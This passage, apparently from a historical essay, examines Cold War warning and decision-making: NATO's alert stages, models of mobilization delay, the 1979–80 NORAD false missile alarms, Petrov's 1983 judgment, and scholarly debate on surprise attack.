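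MacEachin reports that some intelligence officers saw 10 December as the last good opportunity for a more forceful warning. Going public then might have alerted Amin, who was still asking the Soviets for protection, or helped the Soviet officers and officials who opposed the plan. MacEachin thinks the chances were slim, and his caution carries some weight because he had argued for earlier warnings himself.

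Carter and nearly all his senior officials said afterward that the invasion had surprised them, especially its size. But the CIA's *Interagency Intelligence Memorandum Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency*, a 1980 review, claims that analysts gave at least ten days' warning that the Soviets were prepared to invade, and that "no key policymaker should have been surprised." The ten days probably run from 15 December, when a CIA commentary said that Moscow might be in the early stages of mounting major operations. The Alert Memorandum itself came only five days before the airlift, and its wording was milder.

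The CIA review of 1984 also denies that there was an intelligence failure, "with the single exception" of the agencies' reluctance to believe in a massive intervention. That exception is large, since the Soviets did intervene massively. Officials had good warning that more Soviet troops were coming, but the written assessments mostly predicted a smaller operation in support of Amin. Officials could reasonably be surprised when the Soviets killed him and took over the country.

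The strongest American measures came after the invasion. Carter authorized lethal aid to the Afghan resistance, according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Cold War* archive. The United States also joined a multinational boycott of the 1980 Moscow Olympics, according to the State Department's published records. Neither measure depended on advance warning, but if officials had planned them in September, they could have told Moscow about them while the Politburo was still undecided.

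The CIA changed its own procedures the following spring. In *NIC Warning Procedures* (1980), Bruce Clarke, the head of analysis, told the National Intelligence Officers to use their monthly warning meetings to test prevailing assumptions and consider other explanations rather than aim for consensus. He recognized that officers might hold back in a widely read report, and suggested that they put their own views in a separate note to the Director.

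## NATO's alert system and the time allies needed to decide

When Turner warned about Afghanistan, one president could decide what to do. A warning of an imminent Soviet attack on Western Europe would have needed a response from every NATO member, of which there were fifteen for most of the Cold War. The Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), an American general, could order some precautions himself. But he had to ask member governments before mobilizing, and American planners had to guess how long those governments would take to answer.

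### The alert stages

By 1962 NATO had three sets of alert arrangements, which commanders could combine as a crisis developed. The Standing Group, a committee of American, British and French officers that directed the alliance's military planning, described them in its *Study on Alert Measures in Support of Berlin Contingency Plans* (1962). The study concerns Berlin, where the Soviets or the East Germans might block Western access to the city. This version is dated 28 October, the day Khrushchev agreed to remove his missiles from Cuba.

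NATO's formal alert system had three stages and suited a crisis that worsened gradually. A separate State of Military Vigilance covered tense periods that might not lead to conflict. The Counter-Surprise Military System, with two stages named after colors, was for an attack with little or no warning.

| Stage | Situation | Who could declare it |
|---|---|---|
| State of Military Vigilance | A delicate period, with precautions that forces could keep up for a long time | SACEUR and the other major NATO commanders |
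| Simple Alert | First stage of the formal system | The major commanders, once governments had approved; in a sudden emergency, they or their immediate subordinates could act first |
| Reinforced Alert | Second stage | The major commanders, once governments had approved; in an urgent case they could approach the governments concerned individually |
| General Alert | Third stage | Governments only, through NATO's Council or their representatives on it |
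| State Orange | Attack under way or imminent, with little or no warning | The major commanders and their immediate subordinates |
| State Scarlet | The same, with perhaps only minutes left | The same commanders, who could pass the power further down if the nations concerned agreed |

Commanders could act without asking only as far as each government had delegated authority to them beforehand. If a government had delegated none, SACEUR had no authority to put its forces on State Scarlet, even with enemy aircraft on the way.

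The Standing Group listed the Simple Alert measures that SACEUR might want first. His headquarters would add staff and collect more intelligence. Governments would tighten their borders, screen refugees and watch suspected enemy agents more closely. Commanders would bring their units to full strength, guard against sabotage and prepare to blow up bridges and other targets. They would also move atomic weapons from storage sites to the units that would fire them. Moving these weapons is a good reason to want a government's consent, even for the lowest stage of the formal system.

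Planners expected NATO to mobilize at the Reinforced Alert stage. The later stages also gave SACEUR more control over his troops, most of whom answered to their own governments in peacetime. The Standing Group pointed out that he had no authority to deploy them until those governments transferred operational command to him.

### Why governments kept the decision

A government could accept the alert system and still enter a reservation against a particular measure, so commanders had to ask again before using it. The Standing Group thought these reservations extremely serious. Commanders would not know whether or when they could carry out a measure, and countries moving large numbers of troops at different times could get in one another's way. Many measures took several days to have any effect, so lifting the reservations at the last minute "may well prove disastrous."

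Thirteen years after NATO was founded, its officers still had to ask governments to remove as many reservations as they could. For the rest, they wanted each government to tell NATO's commanders in advance when, or under what circumstances, it would consent. They also wanted defense ministries and the Council to develop emergency procedures, where none existed, for working around the clock in a crisis.

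Governments had good reasons to hold back. Calling up reservists takes people from their jobs, and it requires authority under national law, so a NATO commander could not call up Belgian or Danish reservists himself. Brown, Kelly and colleagues (1975) add in *The Timeliness of a NATO Response to an Impending Warsaw Pact Attack* that higher alert stages would disrupt rail and barge traffic and draw on fuel reserves. They expected an unstable government to be more hesitant than a secure one. They also thought that if NATO went through every stage up to full mobilization, it could not easily back down unless the other side made a significant concession.

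At a Council meeting on 5 December 1962, a speaker presented the need for consent as an advantage (minutes in NATO, 1962). Governments had to approve both a Reinforced Alert and any Berlin contingency plan, so they had a "double guarantee" that the alert would match the military action they wanted.

The need for approval could slow NATO's BERCON plans, its larger operations to restore access to Berlin. Planners at NATO (1965) wrote that the alliance had to be on full Reinforced Alert before it carried out any of them. Many measures scheduled for after mobilization would also have to be complete by then. The United States, Britain and France could send small forces to test Soviet intentions without waiting for NATO to reach any formal state of readiness. If the Soviets fought back, NATO might have to start asking for approval during the battle. The Standing Group therefore wanted some alerting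 measures to begin before any Western response.

### Thirty days and twenty-three

In the 1970s American planners often assumed that the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance in Eastern Europe, would mobilize for 30 days before attacking, and that NATO would have 23 days to mobilize its own forces. They assumed NATO would need the other seven days to notice the Pact's mobilization, agree on what it meant and order a response.

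The 30 days were uncertain. A CIA intelligence paper (1974) described Pact plans to mobilize almost the entire force for a European war within one to three days, and found little reason to doubt that the Pact could assemble most of its forces in about three. Moving and supplying an army takes longer than assembling it, so the Pact could not necessarily have launched its largest attack on the fourth day. But if the Pact was willing to attack with the forces it had ready, and NATO needed a week to decide, the attack might have come before NATO began to mobilize.

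A later, more reassuring CIA paper (1977) reported that Soviet planners expected war to follow a crisis long enough for the Pact to mobilize, and that the everyday condition of Pact forces reflected this. Such a crisis would give NATO's governments time to consider the danger, though they might spend much of it hoping that diplomacy would work.

The seven days allowed for NATO's decision were just as doubtful. In 1975 an agency of the Joint Chiefs commissioned Brown and colleagues at a consulting firm to estimate how long NATO would take to decide if the Pact attacked after 30 days. They divided the delay into the time before SACEUR recommended a Reinforced Alert and the time governments then took to agree.

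For the first part, they modeled SACEUR's choice. Six intelligence analysts read an invented series of daily reports and estimated the chance of an attack each day. The estimate rose from 11 percent four days before the Pact began to mobilize to 98 percent on the day before the attack. Officers with command experience then gave 1,000 points to peace without mobilization, 995 to a false alarm, 100 to a war for which NATO had prepared for the full 30 days, and 0 to a war for which it had not prepared at all. A false alarm therefore lowered the score by 5 points, while full readiness in a war raised it by 100, twenty times as much.

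For each day, the model compared the expected values of mobilizing immediately and of waiting. The table shows the calculation for the day the Pact began to mobilize and for a week later. The totals for day 7 follow from the published inputs.

| | Day 0 | Day 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of attack | 19% | 53% |
| Value if the Pact attacks: NATO mobilizes today | 89.9 | 78.2 |
| Value if the Pact attacks: NATO waits | 77.6 | 73.8 |
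| Value if there is no attack: NATO mobilizes today | 995 | 995 |
| Value if there is no attack: NATO waits | 999.75 | 999.75 |
| Expected value of mobilizing today | 823.0 | 509.1 |
| Expected value of waiting | 824.5 | 509.0 |

Waiting during peace is worth slightly less than 1,000 because there is a 5 percent chance that NATO will mobilize unnecessarily later. On day 0 the expected value of mobilizing is 0.19 × 89.9 + 0.81 × 995, or about 823, which is slightly less than the expected value of waiting. On day 7 mobilizing has the higher expected value for the first time, by a tenth of a point.

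A commander who values readiness twenty times as much as avoiding a false alarm would still wait until an attack was more likely than not, because he expects to mobilize soon anyway. On day 7, waiting loses him 4.4 points if the attack comes and saves him 4.75 if it does not. Each postponement can seem to lose him little, but the losses add up if the governments he is relying on take longer than he expects.

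The result also depends heavily on the penalty for a false alarm. If it were 10 points instead of 5, then by the same arithmetic SACEUR would wait on day 7 unless the chance of attack was above about 68 percent. Brown and colleagues admitted that nobody could be sure of the right number. SACEUR might fear that NATO would not survive politically after one or two false alarms, or he might think that if he mobilized and no attack came, people would credit NATO with preventing it.

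They used informal military judgments, rather than a model of the governments, to estimate that the allies would take about eight more days to approve SACEUR's recommendation. They expected governments to be slower than SACEUR to draw conclusions from ambiguous reports, and to spend several days reviewing the evidence and asking for more. This brought the total delay to about 15 days, leaving NATO 15 days to mobilize instead of the usually assumed 23. Allowing for uncertainty about the intelligence, they put the range at 9 to 21 days, still below the usual assumption.

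Brown and colleagues called their figures illustrative and "certainly not definitive." They used a single script in which the Pact made no attempt at deception and nothing NATO did could change its mind. They also expected NATO's forces to be in much better condition than a delay of 15 days suggests. SACEUR would use whatever authority he had, and by day 13 the countries of central Europe would have taken many of the steps in a Reinforced Alert on their own. They would still lack a common decision, and with it the coordination that the Standing Group had worried about.

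### What delay did to the balance of forces

The most useful published figures on how delay affected the balance of forces come from the Congressional Budget Office. Lussier (1988), in *U.S. Ground Forces and the Conventional Balance in Europe*, calculated the ratio of Warsaw Pact to NATO ground forces in central Europe for 90 days after the Pact began to mobilize. She accounted for the number and quality of weapons, but could not account for training, morale, support equipment or aircraft.

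| | Favorable to NATO | Middle case | Less favorable to NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's delay | None | 4 days | 7 days |
| France mobilizes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Poland and Czechoslovakia mobilize | No | Yes | Yes |
| Time for the least prepared Soviet divisions to become operational | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days | 25 days |
| Pact forces for each unit of NATO forces | Never above 1.3 | 1.5 to 1.7 after the first 15 days | Above 3.7 on day 2, and always above 1.7 |

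Most of the experts Lussier cites thought NATO could repel an invasion as long as the overall ratio of Pact to NATO forces stayed below some limit between 1.2 and 2.0. The ratio in the first case is comfortably below that limit, and the middle case suggests a stalemate. In the third, NATO's prospects are poor at the start, when the Pact's forces are gathering and NATO has not begun to mobilize. Even in the middle case, the Pact could concentrate its forces and outnumber NATO by more than 3 to 1 in parts of northern Germany.

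The cases also differ in who fights and how quickly the Soviets prepare, so we can't attribute the whole difference to delay or divide the change in the ratio by seven to find the effect of one day. The officers who advised Brown and colleagues did provide a rough daily estimate, based only on their judgment. In the day 0 calculation, they valued 25 days of NATO mobilization at 89.9 points and about 18 days at 77.6, on a scale where full readiness is worth 100. That is a loss of roughly 1.8 points a day.

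A few days look valuable when compared with Lussier's estimates of what the United States could buy instead. One more American division would have cost about $41 billion over twenty years and lowered the ratio by 2 percent. Ditches and steep, wooded slopes along the border between the two Germanys would have cost at most $5 billion. They might have lowered the ratio by 20 percent ten days after the Pact mobilized, because they would have slowed the attackers while NATO moved into position. This would have given NATO's governments more time to decide in a crisis, but agreeing to build the barriers in peacetime would have been awkward because they emphasized the division of Germany.

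### Czechoslovakia, August 1968

NATO was never attacked during the Cold War, but in 1968 a large Soviet force assembled in central Europe and invaded Czechoslovakia. Alexander Dubček, who became leader of the country's Communist Party that January, had relaxed censorship and promised reform. The Soviet Union and its allies held military exercises in and around Czechoslovakia from June, and on the night of 20 August about 200,000 of their troops crossed its borders.

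American intelligence had followed the build-up through July and knew the Soviets could invade Czechoslovakia. It was less sure that they would, and had trouble following the last moves. A congressional committee later reported that analysts had lost track of a Soviet formation in northern Poland for two weeks, until it turned up in Czechoslovakia. By his own later account, Richard Helms, the Director of Central Intelligence, told President Lyndon Johnson at lunch on 20 August that the Soviets were probably about to invade. Johnson was hoping to announce arms talks with Moscow the next day, and thought the Soviet leaders were meeting to discuss the talks instead. That evening the Soviet ambassador came to the White House and told him about the invasion.

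NATO's commanders apparently had no notice of the invasion date either. SACEUR, General Lyman Lemnitzer, could have declared Military Vigilance within the limits governments had set. But the allies had spent the summer avoiding anything Moscow could use as an excuse to intervene, and West Germany had moved a large exercise away from the Czechoslovak border. NATO did not declare a formal alert after the invasion.

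In his preface to Grabo's manual, Jan Goldman lists Czechoslovakia among the "perceived" warning failures that she witnessed. "Perceived" is fair, because failing to predict the date did little military harm to NATO. Grabo thought the invasion called for no military reply, which also makes sense. None of the allies was prepared to fight for Dubček, and mobilizing would have supported Soviet claims that the West was behind his reforms. It could also have turned an invasion of one country into a confrontation between the two alliances. Grabo still considered such events part of warning intelligence, which she defined to include conflicts that affected American security as well as attacks on the United States and its allies. With a clear warning, Johnson could have postponed his announcement or protested to Moscow before the troops moved.

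The case is less reassuring about the planning assumptions. The Soviets had assembled an invasion force under the cover of exercises, and analysts who could see the troops still disagreed about what they were for. If the target had been West Germany, NATO's governments would have had the same ambiguous evidence and a strong wish to avoid provoking anyone. Brown and colleagues' model allowed only for a Pact that was about to attack NATO and one that was not, so it could not represent this situation. They suggested adding a third possibility, that the Pact was mobilizing against a country outside NATO, such as Czechoslovakia.

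The invasion also left NATO with less time in any later crisis. Several Soviet divisions stayed in Czechoslovakia, where the Soviets had previously kept no permanent garrison, and some were much closer to the West German border.

### Whether slow consent was a weakness

Richard Betts, an American political scientist, argued in his 1982 book *Surprise Attack* that political delay was NATO's main vulnerability. He expected intelligence to pick up signs of a major attack, but he expected leaders to wait because they would doubt the evidence, disagree with one another and fear that mobilizing would start the war they wanted to prevent. NATO's defense depended on reinforcements that would move only after a decision, so a late decision could undo the benefit of a good warning. Betts thought planners should prepare for delay instead of assuming that politicians would act promptly.

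Defenders of the system could answer that slow consent made an accidental war less likely. In 1914 European governments had mobilized in response to one another and found it very hard to stop. A Simple Alert could move atomic weapons out of storage, and Soviet officers who saw this might reasonably have thought NATO was about to attack. With more than a dozen governments involved, at least one was likely to ask whether the evidence was good enough.

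The allies could refuse to mobilize their own armies, but this gave them only partial protection. SACEUR also commanded the American forces in Europe, and Washington could put those forces on alert without asking the North Atlantic Council. It did so in October 1973, and the allies found out afterward. They could not stop the Americans from taking a step that Moscow might see as preparation for war.

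Betts was probably right about how governments would behave, and the estimate of an eight-day delay supports him, though it rests on informal judgment. But that doesn't mean governments should have given SACEUR the power to mobilize. They could delegate measures that were cheap and easy to reverse, such as staffing headquarters and collecting more intelligence, while keeping control of nuclear weapons and the reserves. The Standing Group's request that governments say in advance when they would lift their reservations was sensible. It would have committed them to act if events they had chosen occurred, much as Kennedy's statements about Cuba had committed him, and commanders would have known roughly when to expect an answer.

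### From the Cold War to Ukraine

The danger of a sudden attack receded before the Warsaw Pact dissolved. In September 1989, after the Soviets began withdrawing forces from Eastern Europe, American analysts judged that NATO would have 40 to 50 days' warning of a full-scale offensive. Governments that needed two weeks to decide would still have had most of a month to mobilize.

NATO gave up the Cold War alert stages in the following years and eventually adopted the NATO Crisis Response System. It gives governments a list of measures agreed beforehand, including diplomatic and civil ones, to choose from in a crisis. Like the 1962 system, it has separate arrangements for surprise attack. The Council still makes the major decisions, and it acts only when no member objects.

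Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 made speed important again. NATO created a small force that could begin to move within days, and in June 2015 defense ministers agreed that SACEUR could alert it, assemble it and prepare it to leave before they had decided whether to send it. This dealt with part of the problem Brown and colleagues had described, but SACEUR still needed the Council's permission to deploy the force.

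The allies had months of warning before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. American officials had described the build-up in public and shared intelligence with allied governments, some of which doubted until the end that Russia would attack. A few allies sent ships, aircraft and troops to NATO's eastern members in January and early February. But the Council met under Article 4, the treaty's provision for consultation, and activated NATO's defense plans only on the day of the invasion. Jens Stoltenberg, the secretary general, said that this gave military commanders more authority to move and deploy forces. The next day he announced that NATO was sending parts of its Response Force to defend allied territory for the first time.

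NATO activated its Response Force quickly after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. But Ukraine, like Czechoslovakia in 1968, was outside the alliance, so NATO lost no territory by waiting. The activation is weak evidence that the allies would agree as quickly on a warning alone, with their own territory at risk. In 2023 they approved new regional plans that assign forces to the defense of particular areas, and a year later they replaced the Response Force with an Allied Reaction Force. Commanders now have a better idea of which troops they would receive, but they still depend on the Council, which has had 32 members since Sweden joined in March 2024, to release most of them.

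## Missile warning and the decision within minutes

Brown and colleagues expected NATO's governments to take about two weeks to respond to a Soviet mobilization. A Soviet missile could reach the United States in about half an hour, so American officials had decided in advance who would receive the warning, in what order and by when. The President was last in the sequence. He alone could order a nuclear reply, and he would have only a few minutes to decide whether to do so.

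Intelligence agencies could do little to lengthen that half-hour. American analysts saw "virtually no chance" of giving advance warning of an attack with land-based missiles, according to the Office of the Historian's *Probable Intelligence Warning of Soviet Attack on the US* (1961). In a crisis, they might report rising Soviet readiness a few days ahead. To be certain of an attack, the government had to rely on tactical warning from sensors that detected missiles already in flight.

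### From the sensors to the President

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), gives the fullest public description of the system. Satellites scanned for the heat of rocket motors just after launch, and ground radars then scanned for the missiles themselves. A fault or natural event that caused a false reading in one kind of sensor was unlikely to cause one in the other.

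The data went to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command, at its post inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. Three other command posts depended on NORAD's analysis: Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, the Pentagon's command center, and an alternate center in Maryland. They also received some data directly from the satellites and from radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles. If anything looked threatening or ambiguous, the four posts held a telephone conference, which could escalate through three levels.

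| Conference | Who took part | Number held, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile Display Conference | Duty officers at the command posts | 3,703 routine ones, and 147 about possible threats to North America |
| Threat Assessment Conference | More senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs | 4 |
| Missile Attack Conference | All senior officials, including the President | None, then or earlier |

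Most of the routine conferences dealt with harmless sources of heat that resembled a missile launch. A February 1977 White House table, published by the National Security Archive, describes the higher levels. A Threat Assessment Conference brought in only a White House duty officer. If NORAD had medium or high confidence that the attack was real, the call became a Missile Attack Conference, and its senior member could bring the President into the call without asking permission.

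### How many minutes were left

The deadline mattered most for *launch on warning*, which means firing missiles at an attacker before the attacker's missiles land. Bombers could take off and wait for orders, and submarines at sea could retaliate later. But Minuteman missiles sat in silos that the Soviets could target, and they could not be recalled after launch.

Satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of a land-based missile and the northern radars about 15, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). A 1975 RAND study, summarized elsewhere by the National Security Archive, found that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the President decided to launch them. If the radars confirmed an attack halfway through a 30-minute flight, officials had roughly eight minutes to confer, brief the President and get his decision. Global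 Zero (2020), an anti-nuclear-weapons campaign group, puts radar confirmation at 10 to 15 minutes after launch, which would allow a little more time. A missile from a submarine near the coast might give only three to seven minutes' warning.

No rule required the President to launch, but if he did not decide in time, he would lose the option of using the missiles in the silos under attack. By contrast, an official who received one of Colby's Alert Memoranda could wait a few hours before considering it.

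### The alarm of 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet attack, with more than 200 missiles launched from submarines. Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, explained the false alarm in a memorandum to President Carter. William Odom, the military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, forwarded the memorandum in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979).

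A simulated attack from a test had appeared on NORAD's live warning display. Newspapers reported that a technician had loaded the wrong tape, and Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* repeats that account, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion. NORAD's commander was not sure whether a person, a computer or both were to blame, and later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

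The Pentagon's duty officer called a Threat Assessment Conference. Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon saw that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. The conference judged the alarm false in less than six minutes. NORAD had meanwhile sent up ten fighters, and the aircraft from which the President would direct a nuclear war had taken off without him. Brown assured Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert.

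According to a National Security Archive headline, NORAD concluded eight minutes into the alarm that an "attack was underway." This conflicts with Brown's account, which puts the finding of a false alarm two minutes earlier.

### The alarms of June 1980

The next year's alarms came from the equipment NORAD used to send warnings. NORAD checked that its lines were open by continuously sending the other posts a message formatted like a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some zeros with 2s at random. On 28 May, Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody raised an alert.

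At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, the same screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and seconds later 200. According to Hart and Goldwater, Strategic Air Command telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. In less than two minutes, the duty controller still ordered bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start their engines. The screen cleared, and the crews shut the engines down. According to Brown's report to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), the screen then showed 2,020 missiles, six minutes after the first display. Six minutes later, the Pentagon's screen showed 200, and then 220 that had supposedly already landed.

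Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the posts were seeing different attacks. NORAD's own screen, which got its information by another route, never showed the false missiles, so NORAD could tell the others that there was no attack. But it could not see what it was sending them.

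The Pentagon's duty officer then called a Threat Assessment Conference, which Hart and Goldwater describe as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference set off precautions of its own. After NORAD had confirmed there was no threat, Pacific Command's airborne command post took off and stayed in the air for several hours. The President's command aircraft taxied into position but did not take off. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, about as long as a missile would have taken to arrive from the Soviet Union.

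On 6 June NORAD ran its equipment in the same configuration to find the fault. The fault recurred, and a program meant to catch the error missed it. Strategic Air Command's crews started their engines again, but the Pentagon went no further than a Missile Display Conference, and NORAD rejected the displays at once. The President's aircraft did not move this time, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). Strategic Air Command ended its alert after 17 minutes. In July Brown wrote to Carter that NORAD could not get the suspected chip to fail again under test, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

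### The call to Brzezinski

None of these alarms reached Carter while it lasted, though one apparently came close. Robert Gates, who had worked on the National Security Council staff, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski knew that the President would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He asked Odom to confirm the attack and make sure Strategic Air Command was launching its planes. Odom called back to say there were 2,200 missiles. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called again to say other warning systems had detected no launches.

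The National Security Archive dates the call to 9 November 1979, which fits Gates's explanation that someone put exercise tapes into the computer. But the hour and the number of missiles in his account better fit the false alarm of 3 June 1980. Gates heard the story from Brzezinski, and one of them may have combined the two alarms.

### Petrov's judgment in September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellite data indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning center south of Moscow that received the data, told his superiors it was a false alarm. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected from high clouds registered on the satellites' sensors as the heat of rocket motors.

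There is much less evidence about Petrov's alarm than about the American ones. Yuri Votintsev, the retired general who had commanded the Soviet missile defense forces, disclosed the incident in the 1990s and confirmed Petrov's part in it. His disclosure is good evidence for the false alarm and for Petrov's report, but Moscow does not seem to have released anything like Brown's memoranda. The evidence for Petrov's reasons is his own account, which he gave years later. He said that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he distrusted the new satellite system, and that the ground radars had seen nothing. He also spoke of a gut feeling and said he had been far from certain. He said his superiors later reprimanded him for not keeping his log during the alarm.

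The evidence does not establish that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, although popular accounts often say he did. He could not launch anything, and his superiors could also have waited for the radars. But the Soviets had shot down a South Korean airliner that month, and their leaders were worried about a surprise attack. According to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*, Soviet sensors could give 15 to 30 minutes' warning, while the Pershing II missiles the United States was about to deploy in Europe could strike the western Soviet Union in as little as eight. If Petrov had reported the alarm as a real attack, his superiors would have had very little time to discover the mistake.

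### How well the safeguards worked

A month before the November alarm, Odom had been on another of these calls. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, a West Coast radar indicated with "high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile toward the sea off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that he had wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes." No second radar confirmed the track, and the predicted time of impact passed. The radar had picked up part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. Odom noted that the White House could have connected Brzezinski and Carter instantly, but only to data "on which no confident decision could have been made."

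Any checking of the warning had to happen in the few minutes before the president joined that call, mostly through equipment already in place. Once on the call, he could not have set the warning aside, as Truman could with an estimate about China, or sent an aircraft to look, as Kennedy did over Cuba.

Most of this checking relied on independent sensors. They showed that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 were false, and the Nautilus Institute describes the same method in the procedures of US Strategic Command, which took over Strategic Air Command's nuclear role in 1992. The expected order of detection also helped. After a radar called PARCS caused an alarm in June 1978, Odom noted in *Daily Report Item* (1978) that an attack had seemed very unlikely from the beginning because PARCS was among the last sensors that should detect a missile.

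The graded conferences kept doubtful reports away from the President, and the early precautions were reversible. Hart and Goldwater thought starting the bombers' engines was prudent because the crews would have had only a few minutes to escape a real attack. They concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war, because people had judged the false data correctly. Brown went further, telling Carter in a memorandum quoted by Time that there was "no chance" of any irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer information.

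Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that the false alarms from the failed chip could have been much more dangerous during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. A test was a realistic possibility, since the Soviets had fired training missiles from the Kuril Islands in March 1980. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reported that the area one of them might hit included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. If the chip had failed that night, the satellites would have been detecting real launches while the screens showed 200 missiles.

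The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* suggests that officers were skeptical of the 1979 alarm because tension was low. They were just as skeptical in June 1980, five months after the invasion of Afghanistan, which is somewhat reassuring. But the 1980 alarm filled screens with random 2s, which were easier to disbelieve than the realistic simulation displayed in 1979.

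Sagan also criticizes defense officials for blaming chips and tapes rather than the design of the system. Before November 1979, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request failed for lack of funds, and it got a separate test facility only in September 1980. After the June alarms, NORAD took the missile counts out of its routine message and installed a display that showed what it was sending. Under most conditions, Strategic Air Command's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's data with data from the sensors before alerting the crews.

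These changes made false alarms less likely, but they could not remove the danger that a real attack would be missed. Brown wrote that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms "cause a real alarm to be ignored." Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers who handled the false data so well could have dealt with a real attack that began with similar confusion. Nobody could answer that from the record, because there had never been one.

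### The argument over launch on warning

Brown argued that the option of launching before Soviet missiles landed would deter an attack, because the Soviets could not then count on destroying the Minuteman force in its silos. The Carter administration included the option in the nuclear war plan as "launch under attack." Odom wanted it removed, and argued in a memorandum that the National Security Archive published that the warning systems were "just not good enough" and that the American missiles would hit silos the Soviets had already emptied. Paul Nitze, a veteran official, called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, thought that including the option in the plan weakened older safeguards, such as waiting for confirmation of an attack.

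The critics have the better case as long as enough submarines and bombers would survive to retaliate. A president who waited might lose many of the land-based missiles, but he would not start a nuclear war because of a faulty chip. Under Ronald Reagan's 1981 directive, the United States would not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner," but it would leave the Soviets unsure of what it might do. Launch on warning therefore remained an option, and the President would still have only minutes to decide whether to use it.

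Russia and the United States both kept the option of launching on warning after the Cold War. In January 1995 Russian radars detected a research rocket launched from Norway, and President Boris Yeltsin said he had activated his mobile nuclear command system in response, according to Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019). That alarm reached the person who could order a launch, unlike the American alarms of 1979 and 1980.

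Hart and Goldwater recommended separating the job of judging whether the country was under attack from the job of responding. An officer responsible for both might let his worry about losing the missiles affect his view of the evidence. Global Zero reports that Strategic Command, which briefs the President on his options for a nuclear response, has since also become more central to assessing an attack and notifying him of it.

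## Were the surprises failures of detection or of decision?

The officers who handled the missile alarms of 1979 and 1980 had to recognize false warnings, but students of surprise attack have been more interested in true warnings that did not help the victim. In *Surprise Attack*, Betts (1982) argued that such attacks succeed because political leaders disbelieve the warnings, rather than because intelligence services fail to give them. His strongest example may be Stalin, who had plenty of warning that Germany would attack in June 1941 but believed he could prevent it by avoiding defensive measures that might look provocative.

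In an earlier article, Betts complained that scholars kept asking how to collect better intelligence. He thought governments usually had the evidence, and that getting them to respond to it was harder than collecting it. He also objected that scholars treated surprise as all or nothing and built their theories on single cases.

### Betts and his critics

Roberta Wohlstetter had explained Pearl Harbor differently in her 1962 study of the attack. She called a piece of evidence that pointed to the coming danger a *signal*. *Noise* was everything else that analysts had to read, including good evidence of dangers that never materialized. Nobody could reliably tell the two apart until after the attack, when everyone knew which reports to look for. If she was right, the evidence that Betts found before most attacks looks ample partly because historians have left out the noise.

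Ariel Levite, an Israeli scholar, went further in a 1987 book that compared Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later. Before Pearl Harbor, American intelligence had little that pointed specifically to Hawaii. Before Midway, Navy codebreakers worked out the target, the approximate date and much of the Japanese plan, and Admiral Chester Nimitz had his carriers waiting. Levite concluded that many of the warnings leaders supposedly ignored had been weak, and that leaders respond to good ones. But the choice of Midway favors his argument, because the two countries were already at war and Nimitz did not have to mobilize a country at peace or decide whether Japan meant to fight.

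In his 2013 book, Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, compared attacks that succeeded with attacks and plots that the authorities stopped. He found that stopping an attack took precise warning about that attack and leaders willing to listen. Broad strategic warnings were easier to produce but seldom led anyone to act. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani 2025) quotes his view that scholars have "fundamentally misunderstood" why intelligence fails to prevent surprise attacks. Dahl's finding is a problem for William Colby's view that Alert Memoranda should go out before the adversary had made a decision, when nobody could be precise.

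### When a leader should wait

A leader can believe an attack is possible and still be right to do nothing. Suppose the chance of an attack is *p* and an unprepared country would lose *L* in one. Responding to the warning would mean a loss of *C*, whether or not the attack comes, and would avert a share *r* of *L*.

If the leader waits, the expected loss is *pL*. If he responds, it is *C* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. Responding is better when *prL* is greater than *C*, or in other words when

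*p* > *C* / (*rL*).

Suppose *C* is 1, *L* is 50 and *r* is 0.4. The response would then save 20 if the attack came, so the leader should act whenever the chance of attack is above 1/20, or 5 percent. At exactly 5 percent he would break even, although nineteen out of twenty of his responses would prove unnecessary.

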